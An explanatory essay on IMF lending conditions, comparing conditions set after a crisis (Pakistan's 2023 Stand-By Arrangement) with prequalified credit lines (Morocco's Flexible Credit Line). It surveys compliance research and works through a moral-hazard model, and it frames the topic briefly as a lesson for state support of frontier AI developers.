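# IMF conditions before and after a crisis: prequalified credit lines and their lessons for state support of AI developers

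## What are IMF conditions, and what changes when they come before the crisis?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), founded in 1944, has about 190 member countries and lends to governments short of foreign currency. It also regularly reviews each member's economy, whether or not the member borrows, in what it calls the Article IV consultation. Ommey Nahida, writing for the charity Christian Aid, reports that 86 countries owed the IMF money in October 2025.

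Most of this lending comes with policy requirements, or conditionality. In the usual case, a government asks for a loan when it is already in trouble, agrees requirements with the IMF, and receives the money in instalments as it meets them. Economists call this ex post conditionality. The term is slightly misleading, because the conditions come after the request, and usually after the crisis starts, but still before most of the money. Since 2009 the IMF has also offered credit lines to countries that it has examined in advance and found sound. This examination is called prequalification, and its requirements are ex ante conditions, which a country must meet before the IMF commits any money.

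A state may one day have to rescue a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. It could bargain over safety and conduct once the company is failing, or decide beforehand which developers it would support and what they must already have done. The IMF has years of experience with both approaches.

### Why countries borrow, and why the lender sets terms

A country's balance of payments records what its residents pay to and receive from the rest of the world. When payments exceed receipts, the country must cover the difference with money from foreign lenders and investors or with the central bank's reserves of dollars and other widely accepted currencies. A balance-of-payments crisis begins when foreign funding falls and the reserves run low. Importers cannot get dollars, the currency falls, and the government may default on its foreign debts.

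Pakistan was close to that point in mid-2023. The IMF (2023) blamed a difficult world economy, devastating floods and policy mistakes. IMF staff later reported in *Pakistan* (2024) that reserves had fallen to $4.5 billion by June, less than one month's imports. The central bank had been telling commercial banks which kinds of import should get foreign currency first. Rationing imports in this way is a fair example of what IMF lending is meant to prevent. The IMF's founding treaty gives it the job of lending to countries in this position so that they can correct the problem "without resorting to measures destructive of national or international prosperity".

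The IMF's money comes mainly from its members. Each pays in a subscription, called its quota, which also determines how much it can borrow. Each member's share is set by a formula based on the size of its economy and other factors (Bretton Woods Project, *What types of financing does the IMF provide?*, 2020). The IMF counts quotas and loans in special drawing rights (SDRs), a unit of account whose value follows a basket of five major currencies. One SDR was worth about $1.33 in July 2023, so Pakistan's quota of SDR 2,031 million came to roughly $2.7 billion.

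A bank would charge a risky borrower more or ask for collateral. The IMF charges uniform lending rates whatever the risk, and for this reason *Conditionality and design of IMF-supported programmes* (2019), by a task force of European central banks, likens accepting conditions to providing a kind of collateral. The paper adds that an IMF programme may persuade private lenders to return, because it signals that the IMF approves of the country's policies. Conditions may also limit moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, a government that expects an easy rescue has less reason to keep its debts down.

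But making the rescue unpleasant may lead governments to put off asking for it, because the request itself looks bad to voters or markets. This is the stigma of IMF lending, and a country that waits too long tends to have a bigger problem by the time it asks.

### One Stand-By Arrangement, from request to last instalment

The Stand-By Arrangement (SBA) is the IMF's standard loan. It typically covers 12 to 24 months and cannot exceed 36, according to the IMF's factsheet *The Stand-by Arrangement (SBA)*. Pakistan's lasted only nine months, so it is easy to follow from start to finish.

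On 30 June 2023 the IMF announced a staff-level agreement with Pakistan, a provisional deal between its negotiators and the government. The German broadcaster DW reported in *Pakistan and IMF reach $3 billion stand-by agreement* (2023) that the deal came after an eight-month delay, and that the finance minister, Ishaq Dar, promised to return the signed letter of intent that night. In a letter of intent the borrower describes its programme, usually with a longer memorandum of economic and financial policies attached. Formally, the country proposes the policies and the IMF decides whether to lend in support of them.

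Before Pakistan could receive any money, its parliament had to pass a budget in line with the agreement, and its central bank had to withdraw its circular on import priorities, according to the news site ProPakistani in *IMF Sets 10 Structural Benchmarks for Pakistan to Fulfil Bailout Criteria* (2023). The IMF calls such steps prior actions. They are ex post conditions rather than ex ante ones, even though they precede the loan, because a government agrees to them as part of the deal while it is asking for help.

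The Executive Board, the body of directors who represent the member countries, approved the loan on 12 July. It came to SDR 2,250 million, about $3 billion or 111 percent of Pakistan's quota. Pakistan received SDR 894 million at once. The other 60 percent depended on two quarterly reviews, in which the Board would check several kinds of commitment. The IMF distinguishes them as follows in its general account of conditionality:

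- Quantitative performance criteria are binding numbers for things the authorities control, such as the budget deficit, foreign borrowing or the central bank's reserves.
- Indicative targets are also numbers but more flexible. The IMF uses them to track progress, particularly when the outlook is too uncertain for a binding figure, and can turn them into performance criteria later.
- Structural benchmarks are reforms that often have no natural number attached. Pakistan had ten, including a promise of no further tax amnesties.

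Conditions normally stay within the IMF's core areas of budgets, money, exchange rates and the financial system. The IMF's Guidelines on Conditionality, in force since 2002, allow conditions outside these areas but may require a fuller explanation of why they are critical. They also distinguish conditions on outcomes from conditions on actions, and Pakistan's programme had both. A ceiling on the deficit is a condition on an outcome, which a government can miss through bad luck. Pakistan also had to reset electricity tariffs for the year, an action set as a benchmark for the end of July, and the authorities did so on time.

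The first review shows how much the process depends on judgement. It tested seven performance criteria as of the end of September 2023, and Pakistan met six. It missed the ceiling on the primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments) by an amount that IMF staff called minor and attributed to technical causes. When a country misses a binding criterion, the Board can grant a waiver and continue lending if it believes that the programme will still succeed. Pakistan requested a waiver, and staff supported the request. Pakistan had also missed one structural benchmark, but that needed no waiver because the Board considers benchmarks as part of its overall assessment. On 11 January 2024, more than three months after the test date, the Board completed the review and released SDR 528 million.

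By then the government that had negotiated the loan had left office. Parliament had dissolved in August, and a caretaker government raised energy prices and kept to the budget. Reserves had risen to $8.2 billion by December. The sovereign spread, the extra interest a government pays over a safe benchmark, had fallen from about 23 percentage points in early July to under 15 in late November. One cannot credit the conditions with all of this improvement, because the loan also brought in over $3 billion from friendly governments.

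In its staff report for the second and last review, again titled *Pakistan* (2024), the IMF credited the authorities with stabilising the energy sector's unpaid bills and asked for further reform of state-owned companies. The final instalment followed at the end of April 2024. The education site Unacademy, in *IMF's Stand-By Arrangement* (2024), put it at $1.1 billion, which fits the SDR 828 million not yet paid out under the arrangement. A borrower repays each instalment in eight equal quarterly payments, starting three and a quarter years after receiving the money, so the first payment on the July 2023 instalment fell due in October 2026. By then Pakistan had moved on to another, longer IMF loan.

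Pakistan is not the only country to have missed a target in an otherwise successful review. The Central Bank of Sri Lanka's *IMF Executive Board Completes the Combined Fifth and Sixth Reviews* describes a similar outcome in 2026 under an Extended Fund Facility, a longer loan for deeper problems. Sri Lanka had met its prior actions on fuel and electricity prices and all its numerical targets for December 2025. But it had broken two standing commitments, not to build up new foreign payment arrears and not to impose new import restrictions, and had carried out some reforms late. The Board still released SDR 508 million. Missing an ex post condition therefore opens a discussion but does not automatically stop the money.

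Until the early 1980s, IMF conditions mostly concerned budgets, credit and other broad economic measures. They expanded to structural reform as the IMF lent more to poor and formerly communist countries. On 14 September 2026 the IMF's Board concluded its latest review of conditionality. Channel Africa reports in *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* that future programmes should avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential to restoring stability. The Board kept the basic sequence of request, conditions and instalments.

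### A credit line with nothing to negotiate

Morocco has the other kind of arrangement, a Flexible Credit Line (FCL), which the IMF created in 2009 for countries with very strong policies. Staff begin with the latest Article IV consultation, which has to be very positive. They then assess the country against the criteria listed in the IMF's *Flexible credit line (FCL)* (2023), from public debt and inflation to bank supervision and honest statistics. The criteria all concern what the country has already done and its commitment to carry on. Staff do not draw up a reform programme for the country to complete in return for the money.

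If the assessment goes well, the Board approves an amount. In 2025 it gave Morocco a new two-year line of about $4.5 billion, close to four times the country's quota, to replace an earlier one. Morocco treats the line as precautionary, meaning that it does not plan to draw on it, and it has not done so. The Board's statement, carried by Frontier Africa Reports in *IMF Executive Board Approves New Two-Year US$4.5 Billion Flexible Credit Line Arrangement*, describes the line as insurance against worse global financial conditions, higher commodity prices and more drought. Morocco has also agreed to reduce the amount gradually, if the risks allow.

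If one of those shocks hits, Morocco can draw the whole sum at once, with no prior actions, performance criteria or other new conditions. Pakistan had to meet conditions after signing to receive more than half of its loan. The IMF still monitors a country that draws. Under reforms described in the IMF's *Review of the Flexible Credit Line, the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2023), staff brief the Board after a country draws on a precautionary line, and money used to support the government's budget requires a memorandum of understanding.

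An IMF arrangement can be precautionary without being prequalified. "Precautionary" means that the borrower does not intend to draw the money, though it can still do so. A country can treat an ordinary SBA this way, as Armenia did with a three-year SBA. *IMF Staff Reaches Staff-Level Agreement* records the fifth review of that arrangement. Armenia was going through the same cycle of reviews as Pakistan for money it did not intend to take. Whether conditions are ex ante or ex post depends on when the country has to meet them.

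### The instruments in between

The Precautionary and Liquidity Line (PLL), one of the two remaining credit lines, is for countries with sound economies whose remaining weaknesses keep them out of the FCL. A country must have a good record to qualify and must then meet ex post conditions. The legal text published by the IMF's Legal Department includes standing commitments, such as not running up arrears on foreign debt, and allows for prior actions and structural benchmarks where warranted. A country that needs the money at the outset of a one- to two-year PLL gets it in half-yearly portions, much as under an SBA.

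The Short-term Liquidity Line (SLL), created in 2020, has the same entry standard as the FCL but is smaller and revolving, so a country can borrow again what it has repaid. Few countries have wanted it. The IMF (2025) announced that the line will lapse in April 2027, after Board members showed too little support for even a short extension.

| Instrument | What a country must show first | What it must do afterwards | Borrowing limit, as a share of quota |
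|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | A need for support and a credible programme, sometimes with prior actions | Meet performance criteria and benchmarks; pass regular reviews | 200% a year and 600% in total, more in exceptional cases |
| PLL | Sound policies and a good record | Meet a lighter set of conditions; pass six-monthly reviews if the line lasts one to two years | 300% a year and 600% in total |
| FCL | Very strong policies and a sustained record | No programme conditions; pass a mid-term review if the line lasts two years | No fixed cap |
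| SLL | Same as for the FCL | No programme conditions | 200% |

The IMF's factsheet *The Precautionary and Liquidity Line (PLL)* (2023) gives the limits for the PLL and the general limits that apply to the SBA.

The IMF keeps checking a country after it qualifies for an FCL, which the table does not make clear. A two-year FCL has a mid-term review after the first year, and the country must pass it to keep access for the second. Since the 2023 reforms, staff also brief the Board when a country with one of these lines makes a significant change in economic policy, and a country whose FCL exceeds 200 percent of quota has to explain how it expects to give the line up eventually. Both the FCL and the SBA therefore involve continued checks, but the IMF checks less often under the FCL, once in two years for Morocco against twice in nine months for Pakistan. It also checks for different things. In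 an SBA review, it assesses whether the government has done what it promised in the crisis, while in the mid-term review of an FCL it assesses whether the country would still qualify today.

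## Do countries keep the conditions imposed after a crisis?

Pakistan missed one of its seven binding targets for September 2023, and the IMF paid the next instalment anyway. To judge whether this is normal, it helps to distinguish compliance, enforcement and effectiveness. Compliance is whether a government does what it promised, enforcement is whether the IMF withholds money when the government does not, and effectiveness is whether the economy does better when the government complies. A government may meet every condition without the economy recovering, and it may still receive its money after missing several.

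The IMF's own evidence on effectiveness is mixed. In 2007 its Independent Evaluation Office (IEO), which works separately from IMF staff, evaluated structural conditions, which call for reforms rather than budget or reserve figures. It found only a weak link between meeting such a condition and later reform in the same sector, according to Kincaid's update for the IEO, *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018). The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) is more favourable. Staff rated about three-quarters of 78 finished programmes as at least partly successful, and found more success among countries that had completed their reviews. But a recovering economy also makes reviews easier to complete, so this does not show that the conditions caused the success. There is more evidence on compliance and enforcement.

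### How often programmes break off

The broadest count is in *Compliance, defiance, and the dependency trap*, for which Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis coded the review records of 763 IMF programmes from 1980 to 2015. About two-thirds (512) had compliance problems serious enough to suspend the programme. Of those, 291 never resumed (38 percent of all the programmes).

The coding uses review dates because missing a binding condition delays a review unless the Board waives the condition. A programme counts as interrupted when a review is more than 90 days late under a Stand-By Arrangement, or more than 180 days late under a longer programme. The interruption is temporary if the programme gets back on track and permanent if a scheduled review never takes place. When a new programme replaces an old one, the old one's unfinished reviews do not count.

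A late review does not prove that a government broke its commitments. *Unimplementable by design?* (Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis, 2021) acknowledges that administrative delays or a change of leadership can also hold up a review. The paper uses a smaller dataset of 668 programmes from 1980 to 2009, of which 371 were interrupted and 241 never resumed. The two datasets cannot simply be combined, because the larger one has 95 more programmes but 141 more interruptions, so some of the same programmes must be coded differently.

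A separate measure is the share of a programme's conditions that the Board waived at its reviews. The Board grants a waiver only when it is willing to let a miss pass, so a government that missed a binding condition and lost its IMF funding may never have received one. The number of waivers is therefore a lower bound on non-compliance. Many waivers also cover only small or partial misses, as in Pakistan's case. Programmes with more waived conditions were less likely to break off, as one would expect if the Board uses waivers to keep programmes going.

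A programme is usually interrupted only when the borrower fails to meet a condition and the IMF refuses to overlook it. The counts of interruptions are therefore better evidence about enforcement than about compliance, and they suggest that the IMF withholds money quite often. It is less strict about new loans, and a government that loses one programme can often negotiate another. Borrowers in the larger dataset had six programmes on average over the 35 years, and Kenya, Malawi, Mauritania and Senegal had 13 each.

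Investors may also lose confidence in a country whose programme stops. Reinsberg and colleagues compared the credit ratings that institutional investors gave a country at the start and end of 520 programmes. After a permanent interruption, the rating was about 1.8 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 27 percent of a standard deviation. They found no effect from temporary interruptions. In monthly data for 30 emerging economies, sovereign spreads rose when a review was overdue, but the statistical evidence was weak and the effect of permanent interruptions soon faded. Investors may also have been reacting to the bad news that stopped the programme, such as a widening deficit.

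The authors argue from these results that countries fall into a "dependency trap". The IMF asks for difficult reforms, the programme fails, private lenders charge more, and the country has to return to the IMF. The authors test the earlier links themselves but rely on previous research for the last one, from higher borrowing costs to a new IMF loan.

### Why the IMF's own figures look better

IMF staff examined 133 programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017. Countries met around 90 percent of their quantitative performance criteria, the binding numerical targets. They also carried out 82 percent of their structural conditions, some late, up from 76 percent in the previous review.

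Countries can meet nine targets in ten while most programmes break off, in large part because a programme has many targets and a single miss can hold up a review. Suppose a country faces seven criteria, as Pakistan did, and has a 90 percent chance of meeting each one independently of the others. It would meet all seven in only 48 percent of reviews, and would get through two reviews in a row without a miss only 23 percent of the time. In practice misses tend to come together, for example when growth collapses, so reviews without a miss are probably more common than this.

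The IMF's compliance rates also exclude reviews that never took place. If a country goes off track and stays there, the conditions it would have failed at its next review are not counted. IMF staff note that this biases the rates upwards. The omission matters more than it used to, because they also found a significant increase in programmes going off track.

The IEO's figures look worse mainly because they exclude late compliance. Its 2007 evaluation found that countries implemented about half of their structural conditions on time. Kincaid puts the on-time rate at 52 percent for 2003–07 and 57 percent for 2010–17. The gap between the later figure and the IMF's 82 percent suggests that perhaps a quarter of structural conditions were carried out late, although the periods do not match exactly.

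| Source | Programmes | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinsberg and colleagues, larger dataset | 763, from 1980 to 2015 | Programmes with a very late or missing review | 67% interrupted, 38% permanently |
| Reinsberg and colleagues, smaller dataset | 668, from 1980 to 2009 | Programmes with a very late or missing review | 56% interrupted, 36% permanently |
| Kincaid | Completed reviews, 2003–07 and 2010–17 | Structural conditions met on time | 52%, then 57% |
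| IMF | 133, running between 2011 and 2017 | Structural conditions met on time or late | 82% |
| IMF | The same 133 | Quantitative performance criteria met | About 90% |

These compliance rates do not account for how demanding each condition is. For its 2007 evaluation, the IEO graded 1,306 structural conditions from 43 programmes by depth. Fewer than 5 percent would bring lasting change, as a privatisation might. More than half, such as a one-off change to a controlled price, would have a limited effect. The rest, such as announcing a plan, would achieve little or nothing by themselves. IMF staff later found that countries carried out shallow conditions more often than deeper ones.

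The IMF also changes conditions during a programme, and did so more often in 2011–17 than before. Usually it set a new deadline after a country had fallen behind. Under Serbia's 2015 SBA, some demanding conditions on state-owned companies were delayed and others were replaced with a series of smaller steps, because of limited capacity or resistance from vested interests. A country can therefore comply with a condition that has become easier since it signed the agreement. It can also comply and later reverse the reform, as Greece and Portugal did with some labour market reforms before their programmes had ended.

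A 2009 rule change provides a rough test of whether countries comply more when conditions are binding. Until then, some structural conditions were binding performance criteria and others were non-binding benchmarks. The IMF abolished the binding criteria, partly to reduce stigma, and kept the benchmarks. Kincaid found that countries had met both kinds at the same rate in 2003–07. Compliance with benchmarks rose slightly after the binding criteria were abolished. The IMF may have made the harder reforms binding, in which case the equal rates would hide some effect. But there is little sign here that the threat of an automatic stop to lending made governments reform faster.

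### Does the IMF ask for too much?

In *Unimplementable by design?*, Reinsberg and colleagues argue that the design of IMF programmes may partly explain why so many break off. They test whether programmes with more conditions fail more often, counting only binding conditions set in the first year, since later ones could be a response to trouble that has already begun. After controlling for differences in the economy, politics, donor interest, past borrowing and the loan itself, they find that when the number of conditions rises by one standard deviation, the likelihood of a permanent interruption rises by at least 2.4 percent.

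That is a small effect, and it might not be causal. For example, the IMF may attach more conditions to loans for governments it already distrusts. The study therefore uses differences in the number of conditions that have little to do with the government's current behaviour, by combining the number of countries borrowing from the IMF in a given year with the number of conditions each country typically receives. The estimated effect then rises to at least 11.5 percent. The result also holds in comparisons of programmes within the same country, so lasting national weaknesses cannot explain it.

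Using the larger dataset, Reinsberg and colleagues find that structural conditions make an interruption more likely, while numerical targets for budgets, money and exchange rates do not. The link is clearest for public sector reform, privatisation and the freeing of prices. These reforms are hard to reverse and impose losses on groups able to resist, such as civil servants and protected firms. The losses also come early, while the benefits may arrive only after the government has left office.

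In the headline estimate, the predicted chance of an interruption rises from 40.4 percent for a programme with no binding structural conditions to 88.8 percent for one with 43. Since 43 is the highest number in the sample, the upper figure is a poor guide to an ordinary programme. The lower figure is more useful, because it implies that a programme with no such conditions would still be interrupted about four times in ten. Cutting conditions might therefore reduce interruptions, but many would still occur.

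The method also has a weakness. The authors predict a country's conditions from those in other programmes that began in the same region and year. A regional crisis could lead the IMF to demand more from every country and also make every programme more likely to fail. The authors would then blame the conditions for damage done by the crisis. They try to prevent this by controlling for financial crises and US interest rates, among other things, and they get similar results with a different method of prediction.

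Reinsberg and colleagues argue that the IMF writes programmes it cannot expect countries to complete because its own departments bargain over the contents. The department responsible for a region drafts the programme. Other departments, above all the one responsible for strategy and policy review, then add conditions they consider important. Staff prefer to settle disagreements without involving senior management, and the easiest way is to make the programme more ambitious. A former mission chief, who had led such negotiations, told the researchers that staff lose little reputation if a programme later fails.

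Governments accept the conditions because they need the money and expect some leniency later. Indonesia once agreed to 117 conditions. The IMF's official historian said afterwards that "it was impossible, and everybody recognized it was impossible". This is somewhat at odds with the authors' own interviews, in which IMF staff denied knowingly asking for more than they expect to get.

Older research points towards events outside the IMF's control. Reinsberg and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Mauro Mecagni of 36 programmes for low-income countries between 1986 and 1994. Mecagni traced 33 of 51 interruptions to policy slippages, ten to the breakdown of a government and eight to disagreements about future policy. He attributed the slippages to political events, economic shocks and natural disasters rather than to programme design. His sample was much smaller, but he looked at the cause of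 each interruption, whereas Reinsberg and colleagues do not know which conditions the governments had missed. Both explanations can be true, since an overloaded programme leaves a government less room to cope with a shock.

The IMF has accepted part of the criticism for years but has had limited success in acting on it. It began streamlining its conditions in 2000, yet the IEO found 17 structural conditions per programme-year both before and after. Kincaid reports that conditions per completed review later fell from 9.3 in 2003–07 to 6.2 in 2010–17, but reviews had become more frequent, and the average per programme-year did not change. IMF staff, using a different method, found a 30 percent increase in 2012–17 over the preceding period, as the IMF moved towards longer programmes for structural problems.

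### When a waiver makes sense

The IMF and the government base a programme's targets on forecasts, and a drought or a fall in export prices can make a deficit ceiling harmful as well as difficult to meet. If the government is still following sensible policies, waiving the missed target may be better than insisting on deeper cuts in a recession. On this view, a waiver is part of a well-designed contract, because nobody can write down every contingency in advance.

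Some of the evidence supports this defence. In the 2011–17 programmes, growth fell short of forecasts by slightly more than one percentage point in the short term and about 1.5 points in the medium term. IMF staff attribute about a quarter of the short-term error to weak growth in trading partners and lower commodity prices, which borrowers could not control. They also found that the worst inflation overshoots mostly followed wars, supply problems and large depreciations rather than failures to carry out the conditions.

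Reinsberg and colleagues found that economic shocks during a programme did not make an interruption more likely, after controlling for waivers and other features of the programme. They take this as evidence that bad luck does not explain failure. But we would also expect this result if the Board prevents interruptions by granting waivers to countries hit by shocks. In their smaller dataset, falling reserves did make a permanent interruption more likely, so waivers do not seem to protect every country in difficulty.

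Waivers are harder to defend where the IMF could have foreseen the problem. About two-thirds of the documents requesting a programme in 2011–17 warned that the economy was more likely to fall short of the forecast than to exceed it. Staff also underestimated how much budget cuts and other adjustment would slow growth, and this explains another quarter of the short-term forecast error. In such cases the waiver corrects a mistake in the original programme, and a more cautious forecast would have been better.

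The IMF can also excuse missed targets too often. Staff studied several low-income countries whose debts had risen far above projections, and found that some programmes repeatedly allowed overspending and higher debt limits. If a government expects this, the original target does little to restrain it. An outsider cannot tell sensible adjustments from a habit of giving way just by counting waivers, and would need to know why the Board granted each one.

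### Do important borrowers get easier treatment?

Many political scientists suspect that the reasons are sometimes political. The United States and other large shareholders may want the IMF to go easy on an ally, or on a country whose default would hurt their banks. Reinsberg and colleagues cite work by Randall Stone, Mark Copelovitch, and Axel Dreher and Nathan Jensen, among others. This work suggests that countries aligned with the United States receive milder conditions and are also more likely to break them, because they expect leniency.

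In *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland estimated how much milder conditions were for temporary members of the UN Security Council, whose votes matter to the IMF's large shareholders for a couple of years. This is a useful test because countries do not normally gain a seat as a result of their economic problems. Across as many as 314 arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, Council members received about 30 percent fewer conditions.

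The newer datasets do not confirm a general pattern. Reinsberg and colleagues tested 706 programmes and found no significant link between interruptions and either a seat on the Security Council or voting with the United States or the other G7 countries in the UN. The estimate for Council members points towards fewer interruptions, but it is barely larger than its standard error. The researchers suggest that politics affects the design of a programme more than its enforcement.

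Reinsberg and colleagues' other paper gives little support to that suggestion. Using 592 programmes, they found that Council members had 0.4 more conditions than comparable countries, but with a standard error of 1.8, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about three conditions. They also tested a measure used by Copelovitch, the amount that banks from five leading economies have lent to the country. More lending predicted more conditions, perhaps because the IMF wants stronger safeguards where more is at stake.

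These tests may also miss the most important form of leniency, because all the models control for the extent to which the Board has waived conditions. If the Board helps a favoured country by waiving its failures, the models exclude that help from their estimate of the effect of politics. Neither paper tests whether allies receive more waivers than other countries with similar failures, which would be more revealing.

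*Unimplementable by design?* contains some indirect evidence of favouritism. The link between having many conditions and programme failure disappears for loans that management brought to the Board quickly, which earlier research treats as a sign of importance. It also disappears in years when the G7 countries voted more alike at the UN, and so were better placed to control IMF staff. The authors infer that powerful governments rescue programmes they care about, for instance through waivers. They call these tests far from perfect. Splitting the sample also leaves fewer programmes in each part, which makes a real link harder to detect.

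A systemically important borrower may get an unusually large loan on generous assumptions and still face close supervision. The IMF bent its lending rules for Greece in 2010, but Greece's first two programmes averaged 11 structural conditions per completed review, according to Kincaid, compared with about five for Cyprus, Ireland and Portugal. More than half of the Greek conditions were prior actions.

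In surveys for the IMF's 2018 review, respondents generally thought the IMF treated countries even-handedly, though some had concerns about conditions and the size of loans. These perceptions are weak evidence, since few respondents could compare how the Board treated similar failures. Together, the studies make political leniency plausible in particular cases, but they do not show that it explains most of the IMF's waivers or interruptions.

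### Whose programme is it?

IMF staff often attribute a programme's failure to a lack of country ownership, meaning that the government does not regard the programme as its own. They found strong ownership where a programme built on existing national plans, where the government explained it well to the public, or where the administration was able to carry it out. This seems sensible, but ownership is hard to measure. The IMF's 2018 review uses programme completion as a proxy for ownership and then suggests that completion is falling because ownership is weaker, which is close to circular.

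Conditions and ownership can coexist. The IEO found that some governments had asked for particular conditions to help them push reforms through at home. A minister who already wants a law can tell a reluctant parliament that the loan depends on it.

Making conditions less formal does not seem to have created much ownership. Kincaid interviewed members of the Executive Board and their staff about the end of binding structural criteria in 2009. Most thought the change had neither significantly increased ownership nor reduced stigma, partly because the public did not know that the rules had changed. Borrowing governments were more positive. In a 2012 IMF survey, three-quarters of officials responding for national authorities believed that stigma had fallen, compared with less than 30 percent of the IMF's mission chiefs and resident representatives. Governments also valued not having to formally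 request a waiver, since their opponents could use such a request against them.

The IMF examined these problems again in its 2026 review of conditionality, which covers programmes from January 2018 to December 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. It received 83 responses to a public consultation that spring (IMF, 2026). Channel Africa reports that IMF programmes responded quickly to successive shocks, but that these shocks and implementation failures kept some countries from restoring their external finances. Channel Africa's account gives no compliance rates to compare with those from 2018.

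Most members of the Board supported earlier budget adjustment where necessary and feasible. Several warned against making this a general rule, particularly for poor and fragile countries. Oxfam, in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026), objected that the burden of large cuts made all at once would fall on ordinary people. The research on interruptions does not show whether faster adjustment would also cause more programmes to fail. Reinsberg and colleagues found no link between the number of budget and monetary targets and interruptions, but they did not measure how large or sudden the required cuts were.

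The IMF now plans to compare results regularly with a programme's original targets and to assess each programme more systematically when it ends. The comparisons would be an improvement, because current compliance rates can count a condition as met even after the IMF has postponed or eased it. The IMF will also pilot a strategy for prioritising structural reforms.

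## Why might conditions set before a crisis work better?

Even a strictly enforced IMF programme starts after a government and its banks have taken the risks that led to the crisis. Conditions set in advance could change those earlier choices. Olivier Jeanne and Jeromin Zettelmeyer, two IMF economists, examined the problem in a 2001 paper on bailouts and moral hazard. In their model, a banker invests borrowed money, and the government may rescue the banker's creditors.

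### Why a guarantee favours risk

Suppose a project costs 1. The banker puts in K of his own money and borrows the other 1 − K. The project returns R with probability p, and otherwise nothing. Assume that lenders can see which project he has chosen and need only get back, on average, what they lent. Without a guarantee, they ask for (1 − K)/p when the project succeeds, to make up for the times it fails. The banker's expected net gain is then pR − 1, the same as the country's, so he has good reason to choose the better project.

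If the government guarantees the debt, lenders cannot lose money and ask for only 1 − K in repayment. The banker keeps what he saves in interest. On average the guarantee is worth (1 − p)(1 − K) to him, which is the probability of failure multiplied by the debt the government would pay. It is worth most to a banker who takes large risks with mostly borrowed money.

The following invented example has K = 0.1, so the banker borrows nine-tenths of the cost.

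| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success (p) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Return if it succeeds (R) | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| Interest rate without a guarantee | 5% | 43% |
| Expected net gain without a guarantee | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| Value of the guarantee | 0.045 | 0.270 |
| Expected net gain with a guarantee | 0.109 | 0.285 |

The banker prefers the safe project unless he has a guarantee, which lets him earn far more from the risky project even though it is the worse investment. Taxpayers provide 0.270 of his expected gain of 0.285. Making him invest more of his own money would help, but in this example he would have to put in about 80 percent of the cost before he preferred the safe project again.

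A government in a balance-of-payments crisis may be unable to honour such a guarantee, especially if the bank owes dollars and the central bank has few left. With an IMF loan, the government can pay the bank's creditors now and repay the IMF later out of taxes. The loan therefore makes the guarantee more dependable even if the IMF gets all its money back. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer conclude that the cost falls on taxpayers in the borrowing country, who repay the loan, and not on the IMF's other members.

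### Guaranteeing only the safe choice

Under prequalification, the government would check the banker's project in advance and guarantee the debt only if he had chosen the safe one. He could then expect 0.109 from the safe project and 0.015 from the risky one, so he would choose the safe one.

This assumes lenders believe the government would let an unqualified bank fail. If they think it would rescue the bank anyway with probability q, they will lend at a lower rate, and the risky project is worth 0.015 + 0.27q to the banker. He prefers the risky project once q exceeds about 0.35, so the prequalification test will influence his choice only if lenders expect the government to refuse help at least about two times in three.

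Because qualifying brings a reward, prequalification can work even if lenders have some doubt that the government would refuse a rescue. Without a test, if lenders expected the government to rescue either kind of bank with the same probability, the banker would choose the risky project once that probability passed about 0.22. Prequalification raises this threshold to 0.35, but the banker would still choose the risky project if everyone expected a rescue.

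The size of the rescue also matters. If the government would cover only half of an unqualified bank's debt, the risky project is worth 0.015 + 0.135q, and q must exceed 0.70 for the banker to prefer it. If the government would cover no more than a third, he prefers the safe project even when a rescue is certain. A government that cannot convincingly promise to refuse a rescue may still be able to convince banks that it would limit the amount.

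These thresholds depend on the invented numbers and would be lower if the risky project had a higher return. Whatever the numbers, prequalification works only if it is believable that those who don't qualify will be refused support, or at least treated much worse.

The IMF decides whether a government qualifies for these credit lines by assessing its policies, including how it supervises banks. A government that does not qualify can still seek an ordinary Stand-By Arrangement, so its incentive to qualify depends on how much worse that arrangement is.

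### If countries repay the IMF, is there a subsidy?

In early 1999 Michael Mussa, then the IMF's chief economist, remarked that if countries always repaid, the IMF could not be causing moral hazard. Critics of IMF lending have often assumed instead that rescued countries and their creditors profit at the expense of the IMF's other members. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer (2004) turned Mussa's remark into a formal result in *The Mussa Theorem*. In their model, a country borrows abroad to invest and must renew the debt before the investment pays off. Private lenders will renew it only if they can recover their money from the share of output that the country can credibly promise them. The IMF can recover a larger share, perhaps because it sets conditions or because defaulting on it is more costly.

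For example, suppose a country owes 50, and private lenders can recover up to half of its output while the IMF can recover up to 70 percent. If the country is going to produce 90, private lenders could recover only 45, so they refuse to renew the debt and the country has to abandon the investment. The IMF could recover up to 63, so it can safely lend the 50. If the country is going to produce only 65, the IMF could recover at most 45.5 and should not lend.

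Once investors know that the IMF will lend in a crisis, they lend more and charge less interest. In Jeanne and Zettelmeyer's model, both changes are benefits of insurance that costs nobody else anything, though economists had often treated them as signs of moral hazard. The country may also make less effort to avoid a crisis, just as a household near a fire station may reasonably buy fewer extinguishers. This is efficient if the IMF charges enough interest to cover the risk of default and the government acts in the interest of its own taxpayers. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer argue that researchers should test these two assumptions directly, because capital flows and borrowing costs would change in the same way with or without moral hazard.

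The assumption about interest is easier to defend, but it may still be wrong. When lending rates are uniform, a risky borrower pays a fair rate only if it is almost certain to repay the IMF. A good repayment record may also depend partly on new lending, and if a country repays one IMF loan with money from the next, its record is weak evidence that the first loan was safe. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Main Findings* (2024) notes that a few countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Ukraine, now account for much of the IMF's lending, and that this affects how the IMF deals with them because it wants to avoid missed payments.

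The assumption about governments is more doubtful. Michel Camdessus, then the IMF's managing director, in effect defended it in 1998. He argued that a crisis is too painful for any country to invite one for the sake of an IMF loan, and that private creditors had taken heavy losses (Arora, De Las Casas and colleagues, 2024, *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy*). This argument is strong for countries as a whole, but weaker for a banker who keeps the profits in good years or a minister who expects to be out of office when the debts fall due. The banker example is consistent with Mussa's theorem, because it describes what can happen when the government does not protect its taxpayers.

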